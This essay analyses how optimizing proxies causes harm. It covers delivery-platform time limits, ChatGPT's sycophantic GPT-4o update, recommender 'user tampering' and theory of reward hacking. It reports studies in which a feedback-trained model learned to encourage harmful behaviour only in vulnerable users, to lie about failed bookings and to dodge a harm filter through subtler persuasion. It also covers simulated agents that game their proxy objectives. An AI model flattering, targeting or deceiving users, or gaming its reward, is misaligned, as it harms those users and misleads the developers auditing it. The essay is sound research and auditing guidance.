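Unlike drivers using a navigation app, food delivery riders in China often can't ignore the suggested route without being punished, because the platform that suggests it also sets a time limit and penalizes lateness. The best-known account is Lai's (赖) September 2020 magazine investigation, *外卖骑手，困在系统里* ("Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System"), which draws on six months of reporting and interviews with about 30 riders for the two main platforms, Meituan and Ele.me. Chuang (2020) published an English translation.

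A former manager of a Meituan delivery station told the magazine that the maximum time allowed for a 3 km delivery fell from 60 minutes in 2016 to 45 in 2017 and 38 in 2018. Across the industry, the average delivery took 10 minutes less in 2019 than in 2016. Freelance riders lost half their fee for any late order. Full-time riders worked for stations, and everyone at a station earned less if about 3% or more of its orders were late.

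Sun Ping, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences who has studied riders since 2017, described to Lai how riders' efforts to meet the time limits could make the limits shorter. Riders hurry to avoid penalties, and the platform records their faster trips. The algorithm learns from these records that deliveries take less time than before and shortens the limit, so riders have to hurry more.

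An invented example shows what this loop needs in order to work. Suppose a platform regularly resets its limit to the average of recent trips plus a cushion of 2 minutes, and riders aim to arrive 3 minutes early to be safe. A limit of 38 minutes produces trips of 35 minutes, so the next limit is 37. Every reset removes another minute. If the fastest legal trip takes 34 minutes, riders have to start breaking traffic laws when the limit reaches 36. After eight resets, the limit is 30. In general:

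new limit = old limit − riders' safety margin + platform's cushion

The limit falls whenever the riders' margin is bigger than the cushion, and it stops falling only when riders can't or won't go any faster. This can happen without anyone intending harm, because a trip on the wrong side of the road looks like a shorter legal trip in the records.

This resembles the causal form of Goodhart's law, in which an optimizer's own action changes what a measure means. Before limits were tight, a quick trip mostly meant a short distance or light traffic, but under tight limits it may also mean that the rider ran red lights.

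It is uncertain whether Meituan or Ele.me had such a loop. Sun's description is an expert's account, not a measurement, and the platforms' engineers declined to discuss their algorithms with the magazine. The station manager remembered receiving three separate notices from Meituan to speed up, which sounds more like managers making decisions than software gradually adjusting itself. Delivery times can also fall for harmless reasons. In 2017 Meituan's engineers wrote that better planning let four riders do work that had previously taken five.

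But steering requires only that dangerous riding improves the score, with or without the loop, and the evidence for this is much better. One rider in Shanghai estimated that riding against traffic, which he did on almost every order, saved him five minutes each time. Another thought he could deliver only half as many orders if he obeyed the law. Sometimes the dangerous route came from the platform. A Meituan rider in Guizhou provided a screenshot of directions that would have taken him against traffic for nearly 2 km. A video blogger who tried the job in Beijing found that the app gave her walking directions, which ignore one-way streets, and based her time limit on them. Without the wrong-way stretch, the route would have been longer and its score worse, so by the test of imagining the hazard gone, this is a clearer case of steering than most of the navigation accidents in Lin and colleagues'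 collection.

Delivery records can omit harm to riders. An Ele.me rider, whom the magazine gave the pseudonym Zhu Dahe, swerved to avoid a bicycle and crashed, spilling the food. He phoned the customer to ask them to cancel the order, and paid for the meal himself to avoid a penalty. The platform's records would have shown a cancelled order and no late delivery. Another rider spent so long in the hospital after a van hit him that the system deleted his account for inactivity. Sun found that most riders put up with minor injuries and never made an insurance claim because the process was too complicated. An algorithm trained on such records would have data on the minutes riders saved but on hardly any of their injuries.

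### What the injury figures measure

Lai cites several police counts. In Shanghai, a food delivery rider was killed or injured every 2.5 days on average in the first half of 2017. In Chengdu, over seven months of 2018, the police recorded nearly 10,000 traffic violations by riders, 196 accidents, and 155 people killed or injured. Sina Online's *Delivery rider's solution* (2020) reports 117 accidents, 9 deaths and 134 injuries in Shanghai for all of 2017, but this includes accidents involving parcel couriers.

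English versions of these figures need checking. Chuang's translation omits the fact that the Chengdu figures cover seven months, which makes them look like a total for the year. It also gives the number of electric scooter accidents causing injury or death nationwide from 2013 to 2017 as more than 5.62 million, whereas the Chinese text gives 56,200. Sixth Tone's *After Viral Exposé, China's Takeout Platforms Vow to 'Do Better'* describes the Shanghai figure as a death or "serious injury" every 2.5 days, but the original doesn't describe the injuries as serious.

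The police counts show that many riders were getting hurt, but not how much of this was due to the time limits, because each count is a total for a single period with no comparison. The number of riders was growing, so injuries could have risen even if each trip had been as safe as before. Sun, who has talked to nearly a hundred riders, said that shorter limits were definitely the most important cause of the increase in accidents. That judgment fits what the riders say about their own behavior, but it isn't an estimate of how many injuries a longer limit would prevent.

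Estimating this would require a baseline. One of the riders had previously delivered for KFC, which paid him a steady 9 yuan per order and limited how many orders he could take. A study could compare couriers in jobs like that with platform riders in the same city, using injuries per kilometer so that longer trips don't distort the result. The comparison would be imperfect, because cautious people may prefer the steadier job. A platform could do better by lengthening its time limits in some randomly chosen districts and comparing injuries there with those elsewhere. It would have to get the injury data from hospitals, insurers or the police, because its own delivery records miss much of it.

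### What the platforms and governments changed

Both platforms had tried to make riders safer before 2020, mostly without changing the time limits. Meituan's app interrupted riders with safety videos, which they had to watch before they could receive new orders. One rider said a speeding bicycle hit him while he was stopped at the roadside watching a video during the busiest part of the day. Meituan also ran random checks called "Smiling Action", which gave riders five minutes to stop and send a photo showing a helmet, uniform and badge, or risk a fine of 300 to 1,000 yuan. The checks gave riders who were already late another reason to speed afterward.

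Local police added their own rules. In Shanghai's Pudong district, riders had to wear a numbered vest, and a rider who lost 36 points was permanently banned or dismissed. Riding without the vest cost 12 points, running a red light 6, and riding against traffic 3. The magazine's reporters counted riders on one avenue and found that more than 70% wore the vest during the day, when many officers were on duty, and far fewer after dark. Some riders wearing the vest still broke traffic laws. A rider who ran a red light in a vest lost fewer points than a careful rider without one, so the points were themselves a rather poor proxy for safety.

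The 2020 investigation put pressure on platforms to loosen their delivery time limits. Within two days, Caixin's *Driven by Algorithms, Food Giants' Delivery Riders Win Small Reprieve* (2020) described a "reckoning" for the platforms. Ele.me said customers would be able to give a rider 5 or 10 extra minutes, and riders with good records would be excused for late deliveries. Critics replied that this shifted responsibility to customers. Meituan promised an eight-minute buffer and, in bad weather, longer delivery times or a halt to orders. Riders pointed out that the unrealistic directions remained.

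The effect of an eight-minute buffer depends on whether the platform adds it to the limit once or to the cushion permanently. In the invented example, a single addition would raise the limit from 30 minutes to 38, and eight more resets would bring it back to 30. A permanent addition would make the cushion larger than the riders' margin, and the loop would stop. Sixth Tone's report does not say which kind Meituan meant. A commenter on the social network Weibo pointed out at the time that the buffer could also fail because riders paid by the order might use the extra minutes to take more orders.

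Meituan also promised Bluetooth-linked helmets so that riders wouldn't have to handle their phones while riding. It had already announced a Bluetooth headset in 2018, but none of the Meituan riders the magazine spoke to had received one. In November 2020 China's internet regulator urged technology companies not to let people become "prisoners to algorithms", but according to Chuang, that warning was about consumers.

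India's dispute is more recent and concerns several platforms' advertised promise to deliver within 10 minutes. Gig workers held a nationwide strike on December 31, 2025. On January 13, News On AIR's *Major delivery aggregators agree to remove 10 minute delivery deadline* (2026) reported that the government had met with companies including Blinkit, Zepto, Zomato and Swiggy about delivery times. Citing government sources, it said that the major platforms had agreed to drop the deadline and that Blinkit had already removed it from its branding. *Between recognition and protection* (Swaroop, 2026) explains that India had also recently recognized gig workers in law for the first time.

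Outlook Business describes the agreement as removing the promise from branding and advertisements. This may help if customers complain less about a delivery that takes 15 minutes. But if the software still assigns orders and rates riders by a 10-minute target, riders still have the same reason to speed. To find out whether the agreement had worked, a regulator would need the targets in the riders' app from before and after January 13, along with injury records for the same months.

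## Auditing systems rewarded for engagement or approval

Companies often score chatbots and social media feeds on how users react, such as whether they click, come back the next day, or press a thumbs-up button. This measure is less stable than the time a rider takes to make a delivery, which leaves out injuries but means the same thing for every rider. User reactions work reasonably well for most people, who like good answers and stop using a product that gives bad ones, but not for people who enjoy something now that hurts them later. For example, a man who believes that strangers are following him may give a chatbot a high rating for agreeing.

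### How 2% of users can decide the result

Suppose a developer compares two versions of a chatbot by their average rating, on a scale from 0 to 1. All the numbers here are invented. For 98% of users, the versions are equally good. The other 2% have delusions, and they give 0.70 to a version that gently questions their beliefs and 0.95 to one that validates them. The average therefore rises by

0.02 × (0.95 − 0.70) = 0.005

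If everyone else rates both versions at 0.70, the average rises from 0.700 to 0.705. Training on the average alone will favor the version that validates delusions, because the score has no penalty for doing so.

The majority's ratings can sometimes prevent this. If validation annoyed the other 98% enough to lower their ratings by slightly more than 0.005, the gain would disappear. But a chatbot that can identify which users want validation can give it only to them, so the other users never see it and have no reason to lower their ratings.

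An A/B test, in which a developer gives each version to a randomly chosen group of users, is unlikely to reveal the problem either. The developer would need about 130,000 ratings of each version for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of thumbs-up ratings from 0.700 to 0.705. Among the affected users alone, about 30 ratings of each version would be enough, because the difference is much larger. But the developer would have to know who those users were, and even then the ratings would show only that they liked the new version a lot more.

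Return visits have the same weakness. Someone who talks to a chatbot all night, every night, counts as a loyal user. If that person is hospitalized, the visits stop, and the data look the same as if they had lost interest, so the harm goes unrecorded.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case involves OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, because the company published an account of its own mistake. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trained updates to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of reply more common. The signals measure things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply, so the outcome depends on how they are weighted. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

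Users' approval influenced the update in training and again when OpenAI chose among versions of it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. Engineers had made many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. A version known internally as HH did best in A/B tests of these. Users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees. The return rate had become an important measure at OpenAI by then.

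Results from the offline tests, which OpenAI runs before giving a model to any users, were generally good too. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged it and Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for it in 2022. Some expert testers did say the model felt slightly off, and the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to flatter users and keep them talking. OpenAI gave the test results more weight than these impressions.

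The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users complained almost immediately. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday, the company started restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

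It is less certain how much of this the thumbs-up signal caused. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's teams concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI was more cautious in its own account. It wrote that the update also included changes to memory and fresher data, and that each change had looked beneficial on its own. Its "early assessment" was that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. To find out how much each change contributed, OpenAI would have had to retrain the model several times, leaving out one change at a time. OpenAI doesn't report doing this.

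The rollback didn't fully solve the problem either. OpenAI described the restored March version as more balanced, but it was one of "the last couple of" updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had already called too sycophantic in a post. The company didn't want to go back further and lose that version's gains in math, science and coding.

### From sycophancy to psychiatric crises

HH was in use for less than a week, so it can't account for most of the harm associated with ChatGPT's sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to the hospital, and three died. They describe the chatbot agreeing uncritically with some people throughout the spring and summer of 2025, and Altman and other OpenAI leaders had been getting puzzling emails from users since March. If sycophancy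 contributed to these crises, most of it probably came from versions that OpenAI didn't withdraw.

Fifty cases among 800 million weekly users could be a small part of a large problem, or roughly what would have happened anyway. Reporters are much more likely to hear about people who got worse while using a chatbot than about people it calmed down or persuaded to see a doctor.

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default model with GPT-5, which was less validating. It then analyzed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

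These figures measure how common the signs are among users, not what caused them. People had psychosis and mania long before chatbots, and someone in a manic episode may well talk to ChatGPT more than usual. The 0.07% could be the same whether ChatGPT caused all of these cases or none. It also describes users of the safer model, so we can't use it to estimate how many people GPT-4o harmed. Even as a measure of prevalence, it depends on a very accurate detector. A detector that wrongly flagged 1 healthy user in 2,000 would produce 0.05% from false positives alone.

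OpenAI could investigate whether a model version increases possible signs of psychosis, because it already assigns versions to users at random in A/B tests. It would need to count these signs in each group, along with thumbs-up ratings. If 0.07% of users show them with one version, a test would need about 34,000 users per version for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, and about 2.4 million per version for the same chance of detecting a 10% relative increase. OpenAI has enough users for both.

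An earlier study by OpenAI and MIT followed 981 people recruited to use ChatGPT daily for a month. The people with the worst mental and social outcomes were, on average, the heaviest users. But participants chose how long to talk, so some may have used ChatGPT more because they were already lonely or unwell.

Randomized experiments give clearer answers about milder harms. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic advice about conflicts with others made participants more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. Participants still rated the sycophantic replies as better and were more willing to use that model again. A company that measured only the ratings would have concluded that sycophancy had improved the product.

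### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Courts have also started to consider cause. Adam Raine, a California teenager, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and died by suicide in April. His parents sued OpenAI that August. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases against the company, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) lists the Raine case among them. The proceedings were still at an early stage in August 2026, when the judge approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

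States have also sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general filed coordinated suits on October 14. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that these complaints mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims. The complaints also present sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users and increase engagement. The GPT-4o record supports a weaker claim, that OpenAI favored a version partly because people came back to it more often, and doesn't show that anyone at the company wanted it to flatter users.

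None of the cases appears to have reached a verdict by early December 2026. Some of the plaintiffs were ill before they used the chatbot. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a suit by a man with bipolar disorder, who alleges that ChatGPT worsened delusions he already had. Judging the chatbot's effect requires knowing what would have happened if he had talked to a less agreeable chatbot, or to none, and a single patient's history can't show that. The lawsuits may still be informative if they force OpenAI to disclose its A/B test results.

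### Models that learn whom to manipulate

In the invented example, the chatbot does best if it can tell which users want validation. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training on users' ratings would teach a model to do this. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave the ratings. After each round, the researchers trained the model toward conversations that got a thumbs-up and away from those that got a thumbs-down, then repeated the process with the new model.

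The simulated users had four kinds of conversations with the model: therapy-like chats, bookings that failed because of a software error, advice about trying something harmful, and political questions. At first, all of them gave ratings that could reward bad behavior. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging drug use and violence in the therapy chats and telling customers that failed bookings had gone through.

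Realistically, not everyone in a therapy chat would reward encouragement of harmful behavior, so Williams and colleagues divided those users into two groups. Most were independent people who preferred sound advice. The rest had background descriptions implying that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and they gave a thumbs-up for encouragement. Even when this second group was only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in them while behaving well with everyone else. It could do this even if the descriptions didn't reveal who was gullible, as long as the groups differed in some other way.

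Behavior like this is easy to miss. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a random sample of 100 conversations would include two of them on average, and none 13% of the time. Public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity didn't detect the behavior either. With 2% of users vulnerable, the trained model scored no differently from the original.

The researchers then tried two remedies. One was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This hardly reduced the harmful behavior in the therapy chats but improved the benchmark scores, so a developer relying on the benchmarks would have been falsely reassured.

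The other remedy was to have a second language model read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This worked better, though none of the four versions tested was clearly the best. In the therapy and political conversations, the filter removed most of the bad examples, but the model could still learn to be harmful from the borderline ones that got through. In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model instead learned to talk customers out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather, which is harder to recognize as misconduct.

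These results show that training can produce targeting without anyone intending it, but not how often this happens in commercial chatbots. The simulated users were more consistent than real people, and the groups were easier to tell apart than real ones may be. But a real chatbot may remember months of conversations with a user, which would give it more information than a short description. Companies could reduce the risk by relying more on paid raters, because a model normally has no information about the rater and can't adapt to that person's weaknesses.

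Later work with real data supports parts of this account. Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often score agreement above correction, which suggests that using paid raters doesn't remove the incentive to flatter. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, looking for ones that could distort users' beliefs or values, or lead them to act against their values. Severe cases made up fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations, but users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more potential for these effects, as the invented example assumes. The study didn't test whether a model had learned to seek out particular users.

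### What a feed causes and what its users seek

Social media recommenders are also difficult to audit because people look for harmful material themselves. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died in November 2017 from an act of self-harm after seeing thousands of posts about depression, self-harm and suicide. Leigh Day, the family's law firm, quotes the inquest's conclusion in *Molly Russell’s family call for urgent changes to online safety* (2022). Coroner Andrew Walker found that the material had contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way", and that the platforms' algorithms had sometimes led to "binge periods" of content, some of which Molly had not requested.

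The recommender may have caused Molly to see more harmful posts, and those posts may have made her illness worse. The inquest had good evidence for the second effect, including the posts themselves and a child psychologist's testimony about their impact. Its evidence for the first is harder to quantify. According to Malay Mail (2023), Molly saved, shared or liked 16,300 Instagram posts in her last six months, of which 2,100, or about 13%, were about depression, self-harm or suicide. That percentage covers only the posts she responded to. To estimate the recommender's effect, an auditor would need every post Instagram showed her, a record of which ones she had searched for or subscribed to, and an idea of what an unranked feed would have contained.

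Even the posts Molly had responded to were hard to get. Meta, which owns Instagram, handed over more than 1,200 of them only in August 2022, less than a month before the inquest began. The platforms disagreed about what counted as harm. Pinterest's representative admitted that the site had not been safe when Molly used it, while Meta's said that most of the posts she had viewed were safe. An audit using Meta's definition would have counted few harmful recommendations, regardless of how the feed chose posts.

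The distinction between what a platform recommends and what a user seeks now also matters in American law. Ten-year-old Nylah Anderson died after attempting the "Blackout Challenge", a dare that involves self-asphyxiation, and her mother sued TikTok. Section 230 generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Section 230 didn't bar claims about the app's recommendations, because these were TikTok's own speech. The court added that TikTok's position might be different if Nylah had found a video of the challenge by searching for it.

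The ruling didn't establish that the recommendation caused her death, because at that stage of a case judges have to assume that the facts in the complaint are true. *Bonkers Opinion Repeals Section 230 In the Third Circuit* (Goldman, 2024) criticizes the ruling and points out that the Blackout Challenge is older than TikTok and even the internet. Some children would have tried it without the app, and they belong in the baseline. But a feed could greatly increase the number of children who see the challenge, so the challenge's age isn't evidence that the recommender had no effect.

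In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) estimated such an effect for political videos. They used bots that first watched the same videos as a real person, so that YouTube would treat them like that person. One bot then kept copying the person's choices, while others followed YouTube's recommendations according to a fixed rule. Because the bots shared the same history, any later difference in what they watched reflected the difference between the person's choices and YouTube's recommendations.

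On average, the bots that followed the recommendations saw less partisan content than the bots that copied real people. The gap was largest for people who watched a lot of partisan content, so YouTube's recommender seems to have moderated what they would otherwise have chosen. When bots switched from partisan to moderate videos, the sidebar recommendations took about 30 videos to stop reflecting the earlier preference, and the home page changed more slowly. The results apply to YouTube after it changed its algorithm in 2019.

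This finding is strong evidence against the idea that every engagement-driven feed leads people to extremes, but it shouldn't be extended to self-harm content or to every platform. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli et al., 2025) compared Twitter's ranking with a reverse-chronological feed. Twitter's ranking showed users more angry content and more hostility toward political opponents, and users didn't prefer the political posts it selected. The earlier study compared the recommender with people's own choices rather than with a simple rule for ordering posts, and a recommender could look moderate by the first standard but harmful by the second.

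### Recommendations that change the user

Bots are also limited as stand-ins for people because videos don't change their opinions. A recommender might gain clicks by making a user easier to please, and an audit using bots that follow a fixed rule can't detect this. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, call this problem *user tampering*. By their definition, a recommender exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would have learned to make if its recommendations couldn't affect users' preferences.

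They demonstrated it in a simulation with five users, ranging from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. On each of 30 turns, the recommender showed a left-wing, centrist or right-wing post and earned a reward if the user clicked. The simulation also included a simplified form of polarization, in which seeing posts from the opposing side made users more likely to click on posts from their own.

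The recommender learned to exploit this with every user except the centrist. With the left-wing users, it spent about the first quarter of the session finding out what they liked. Next it showed them mostly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked. It then switched to left-wing posts, and the users now clicked these more often than they would have at the start.

A rough calculation shows why this increases clicks. The strongly left-wing user initially clicks on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of right-wing ones, so 30 left-wing posts would get 12 clicks. Suppose eight right-wing posts are enough to raise the user's click rate on left-wing posts to 75%, the highest the simulation allows. Those eight posts get 0.8 clicks and the other 22, all left-wing, get 16.5, for a total of 17.3.

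In a session of 14 posts, the same strategy would get 5.3 clicks instead of 5.6, so maximizing clicks would not favor it. The incentive to change people is therefore small when the reward is for the next click, but may be large when it is for clicks over a long period. But short-term rewards aren't always safe. In Williams and colleagues' study, conversations lasted only one or two turns, and the model still learned to exploit weaknesses that users already had.

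Kasirzadeh and Evans show that a standard learning algorithm will use a polarization effect if there is one. Their result can't show how easily real feeds polarize people, because they built the effect into the simulation. One proposed remedy is a path-specific objective, which gives the system no credit for clicks gained by changing the user.

A platform could test whether its recommender changes users' tastes by giving a randomly chosen group a chronological feed for several months, then showing the same set of posts to that group and to users who had kept the usual feed. If the groups clicked on different things, the recommender had changed people's tastes. The test couldn't show whether the recommender had learned to do this because it increased clicks.

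### How to carry out the audit

An audit of a chatbot or feed should be able to detect harm that the engagement figures would count as success.

1. **Keep a comparison group.** Assign users to the old and new versions at random. If an update adds a reward signal, train another version without that signal, so that its effect can be separated from the other changes.

2. **Define heavy and vulnerable users before the test starts.** Heavy users might be the 1% who spent the most time on the product in the previous month. If the auditor waits until the end to identify them, the new version may already have turned some moderate users into heavy ones, and the two groups will no longer be comparable. Vulnerable users are harder to identify. One option is to recruit volunteers who answer health questions first, with strict limits on who can see the answers.

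3. **Follow people for months, including those who leave.** The appeal of flattery is immediate, while its costs may take longer to appear. A sample of users who stopped coming back should get a follow-up call or survey, because some of the worst outcomes will be among them.

4. **Measure harm separately from engagement.** Clinicians could read conversations without knowing which version produced them, and surveys could ask about sleep, relationships and hospital visits. The clinicians need to see whole conversations. When Stanford psychiatrists and the nonprofit Common Sense Media evaluated GPT-5, it recognized mental health problems better than GPT-4o but missed harmful patterns that developed over many exchanges, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The results should also stay out of training, or the model may learn to satisfy the measure, as the booking model did with the filter.

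5. **Check for targeting.** Send the chatbot the same request twice, changing only what it knows about the user. The requests should resemble the conversations it trained on, since Williams and colleagues found that general benchmarks missed the problem.

The table shows what such an audit might find in the 2% example if each version had 100,000 users. The harm figures are also invented.

| Group | Users of each version | Average rating, old → new | Serious harms, old → new |
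|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable users | 2,000 | 0.70 → 0.95 | 20 → 60 |
| Everyone else | 98,000 | 0.70 → 0.70 | 29 → 29 |
| All users | 100,000 | 0.700 → 0.705 | 49 → 89 |

The new version has better ratings in every row where the ratings change. But serious harms nearly doubled, and the breakdown by group shows that the whole increase was among vulnerable users. Without the breakdown, a developer might conclude that the risk had risen slightly for everyone and respond with a general warning, which the people in danger would probably ignore. The developer should decide before the test how much harm would halt the release, since good ratings will make it tempting to explain the harm away afterward.

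The audit needs repeating when the company changes its targets, even if the model seems safe. In October 2025, two months after OpenAI released GPT-5, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily active users 5% by the end of the year. If engineers adjusted the model to meet that goal, test results from August would be a poor guide to the new version.

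## What testing a proxy can guarantee

An audit that finds no sign of harm is reassuring only if the auditor examined enough cases and the system will behave in use as it did in the test. A designer can use simple statistics to work out how many cases are enough. Predicting behavior in use is harder, because optimizing a proxy can lead a system to do things that nobody was doing when the designer checked the proxy.

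### How many clean trials are enough

If a hazard has probability *p* on each of *n* independent trials, the chance of seeing no events is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the hazard is rarer than 1 in 10,000, a designer needs enough clean trials that a hazard this common would have appeared at least once 95% of the time:

(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ 29,956

In general, ruling out a risk of *p* takes about 3/*p* trials, or about 3 million for a risk of one in a million. These figures assume that no events occur. If one does, the designer needs about 47,000 trials in all to support the 1 in 10,000 limit.

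The trials also have to be independent, and trips on the same day in the same city usually aren't. An evacuation order covers a whole neighborhood for hours, so 30,000 trips over 100 days may be closer to 100 trials than to 30,000. A hundred days without a failure rule out only hazards that occur on more than about 3% of days. If no evacuation happened during the test, the result shows that evacuations are rare, but not what the app does during one.

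The trials must come from the optimized system's own behavior. Suppose drivers choosing their own routes would meet an evacuated street on 1 trip in 100,000. A designer who replays 30,000 of their trips has a 74% chance of finding no evacuated streets. But if the app has an exposure ratio of 45, as in the invented detour, it will send drivers to an evacuated street on about 1 trip in 2,200, more than four times the limit the test seemed to establish. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that a designer needs to validate a proxy under the selection pressure it will face in use.

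In one useful case, test results still limit the risk after an app starts comparing more options. Suppose an app picks the best-scoring of 10 candidate routes and passes 30,000 independent trials, which supports a limit of 1 in 10,000. It then starts comparing 50 routes. The best of 50 is also the best of five winners, each from a group of 10, so the risk is at most five times what it was. The designer can claim a limit of 1 in 2,000 without running another test. By the same reasoning, 300,000 clean trials of the baseline would support a limit of 1 in 10,000 for the best of 10.

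This works only if the candidates keep coming from the same baseline. A system trained on the proxy may learn to produce candidates that the baseline almost never would.

### A good correlation can break down

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) used a traffic simulator to train a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, to control a few autonomous cars among simulated human drivers. The true objective was a low total commute time for all vehicles, and the proxy was average speed. When people drive normally, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes, so the proxy looks sensible.

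The trained cars stopped on the highway on-ramps and waited there indefinitely, which raised the average speed by letting the highway traffic move freely. On the true objective, they scored about 25 times worse than the baseline, which imitated human driving (−57.38 against −2.28, in thousands). Human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on an on-ramp, so data on their driving could not have shown that doing so raises the average speed while making commutes longer.

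Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy reasonable if it correlates with the true objective over the situations and actions that occur under the baseline policy. *Reward hacking* occurs when a policy optimized for that proxy does worse on the true objective than the baseline does. The correlation requirement excludes measures that never made sense, such as the exact opposite of the goal. A mediocre result doesn't count as hacking unless it is worse than the baseline's.

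Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern in all five environments. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, for example, the proxy prioritized reducing the cost of insulin, and optimizing it left patients far worse off than under the baseline treatment. These environments can't show how common reward hacking is, because researchers had already studied several of them as examples of it. They also derive a remedy from their definition, which is to keep the optimized policy close to the baseline.

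Even a very high correlation between a proxy and true value gives little protection against catastrophic choices when a system searches many options. Suppose the options' true values follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each option's proxy score equals its true value, except that 1 option in 10,000 has a true value of −10 and a proxy score of +5. The correlation is still about 0.99, and a designer who checks 1,000 random options has a 90% chance of finding no bad ones. But a system that searches 10,000 options has a 63% chance of including at least one bad option, which will almost certainly get the highest score. The average true value of the system's choice is about −5, compared with about 0 for an option picked at random.

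### When one wrong score is enough

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows how accurate a proxy would have to be to rule this out completely in several simplified worlds. One of these worlds has a finite number of states, and people value each state between 0 (the worst imaginable) and 1 (perfect). The designers can guarantee that the proxy gives the wrong value to no more than a certain share of the states. A proxy is *catastrophic* if optimizing it hard enough drives the true value to the lowest level available, regardless of the starting point and the method of optimization.

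If no state is perfect, a proxy can be catastrophic even if it scores only one state wrongly. It can give the worst state a perfect score of 1, higher than any other state's, so a strong enough optimizer ends up there. To rule this out, the designers would have to guarantee that the proxy scores every state correctly.

Perfect states make the guarantee easier to obtain. The maximum score is 1, so a state the proxy scores wrongly can at best tie with a perfect state it scores correctly. A proxy can therefore be catastrophic only if it scores every perfect state wrongly, as well as the worst state. In a world of 1,000 states with five perfect ones, that takes at least six errors (as long as people assign at least three different values).

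Cross and colleagues illustrate the first result with two trains approaching a junction with two switches. Turning slows a train, and if both turn, they crash.

| Switch settings | True value | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The proxy is right about three of the four settings, and a system that optimizes it will choose the crash.

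With four settings, anyone who checked them all would notice the error. But each extra switch doubles the number of settings, so a junction with 10 switches has 1,024. A proxy that misjudges only the worst of these judges 99.9% of them correctly. In the small table, the correlation between the two columns is slightly negative, which would alert a designer. With 1,024 settings whose true values range evenly from 0 to 0.9, a single error of this kind leaves the correlation at about 0.99. A tester who draws 1,000 settings at random, allowing repeats, will miss the error 38% of the time. Checking all 1,024 would find it, but a junction with 30 switches has more than a billion settings.

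Designers can't check every state, even in principle, when the states are continuous, as speeds and positions are. Cross and colleagues assume here that designers can test the proxy on random states and guarantee that it is rarely off by more than some tolerance. A catastrophic proxy still exists, however small the tolerance and however rare the larger errors. Cross and colleagues construct one by adjusting the true values slightly so that every state scores below 1, then adding a narrow spike that reaches 1 at the worst state. The spike can always be narrow enough that random tests almost never land on it. Testing the worst state on purpose doesn't solve the problem, because another proxy can still lead to states almost as bad.

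### Would training produce such a proxy?

The theorem shows that these proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the proxy with the spike "not particularly natural." They expect that most natural proxies that pass a strict test would be well aligned with what people want. Calculating the risk would require knowing how likely training is to produce each possible proxy. Machine learning seems more likely to produce simple functions, which makes an isolated spike less likely. But a function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it, so we can't derive a probability from this tendency.

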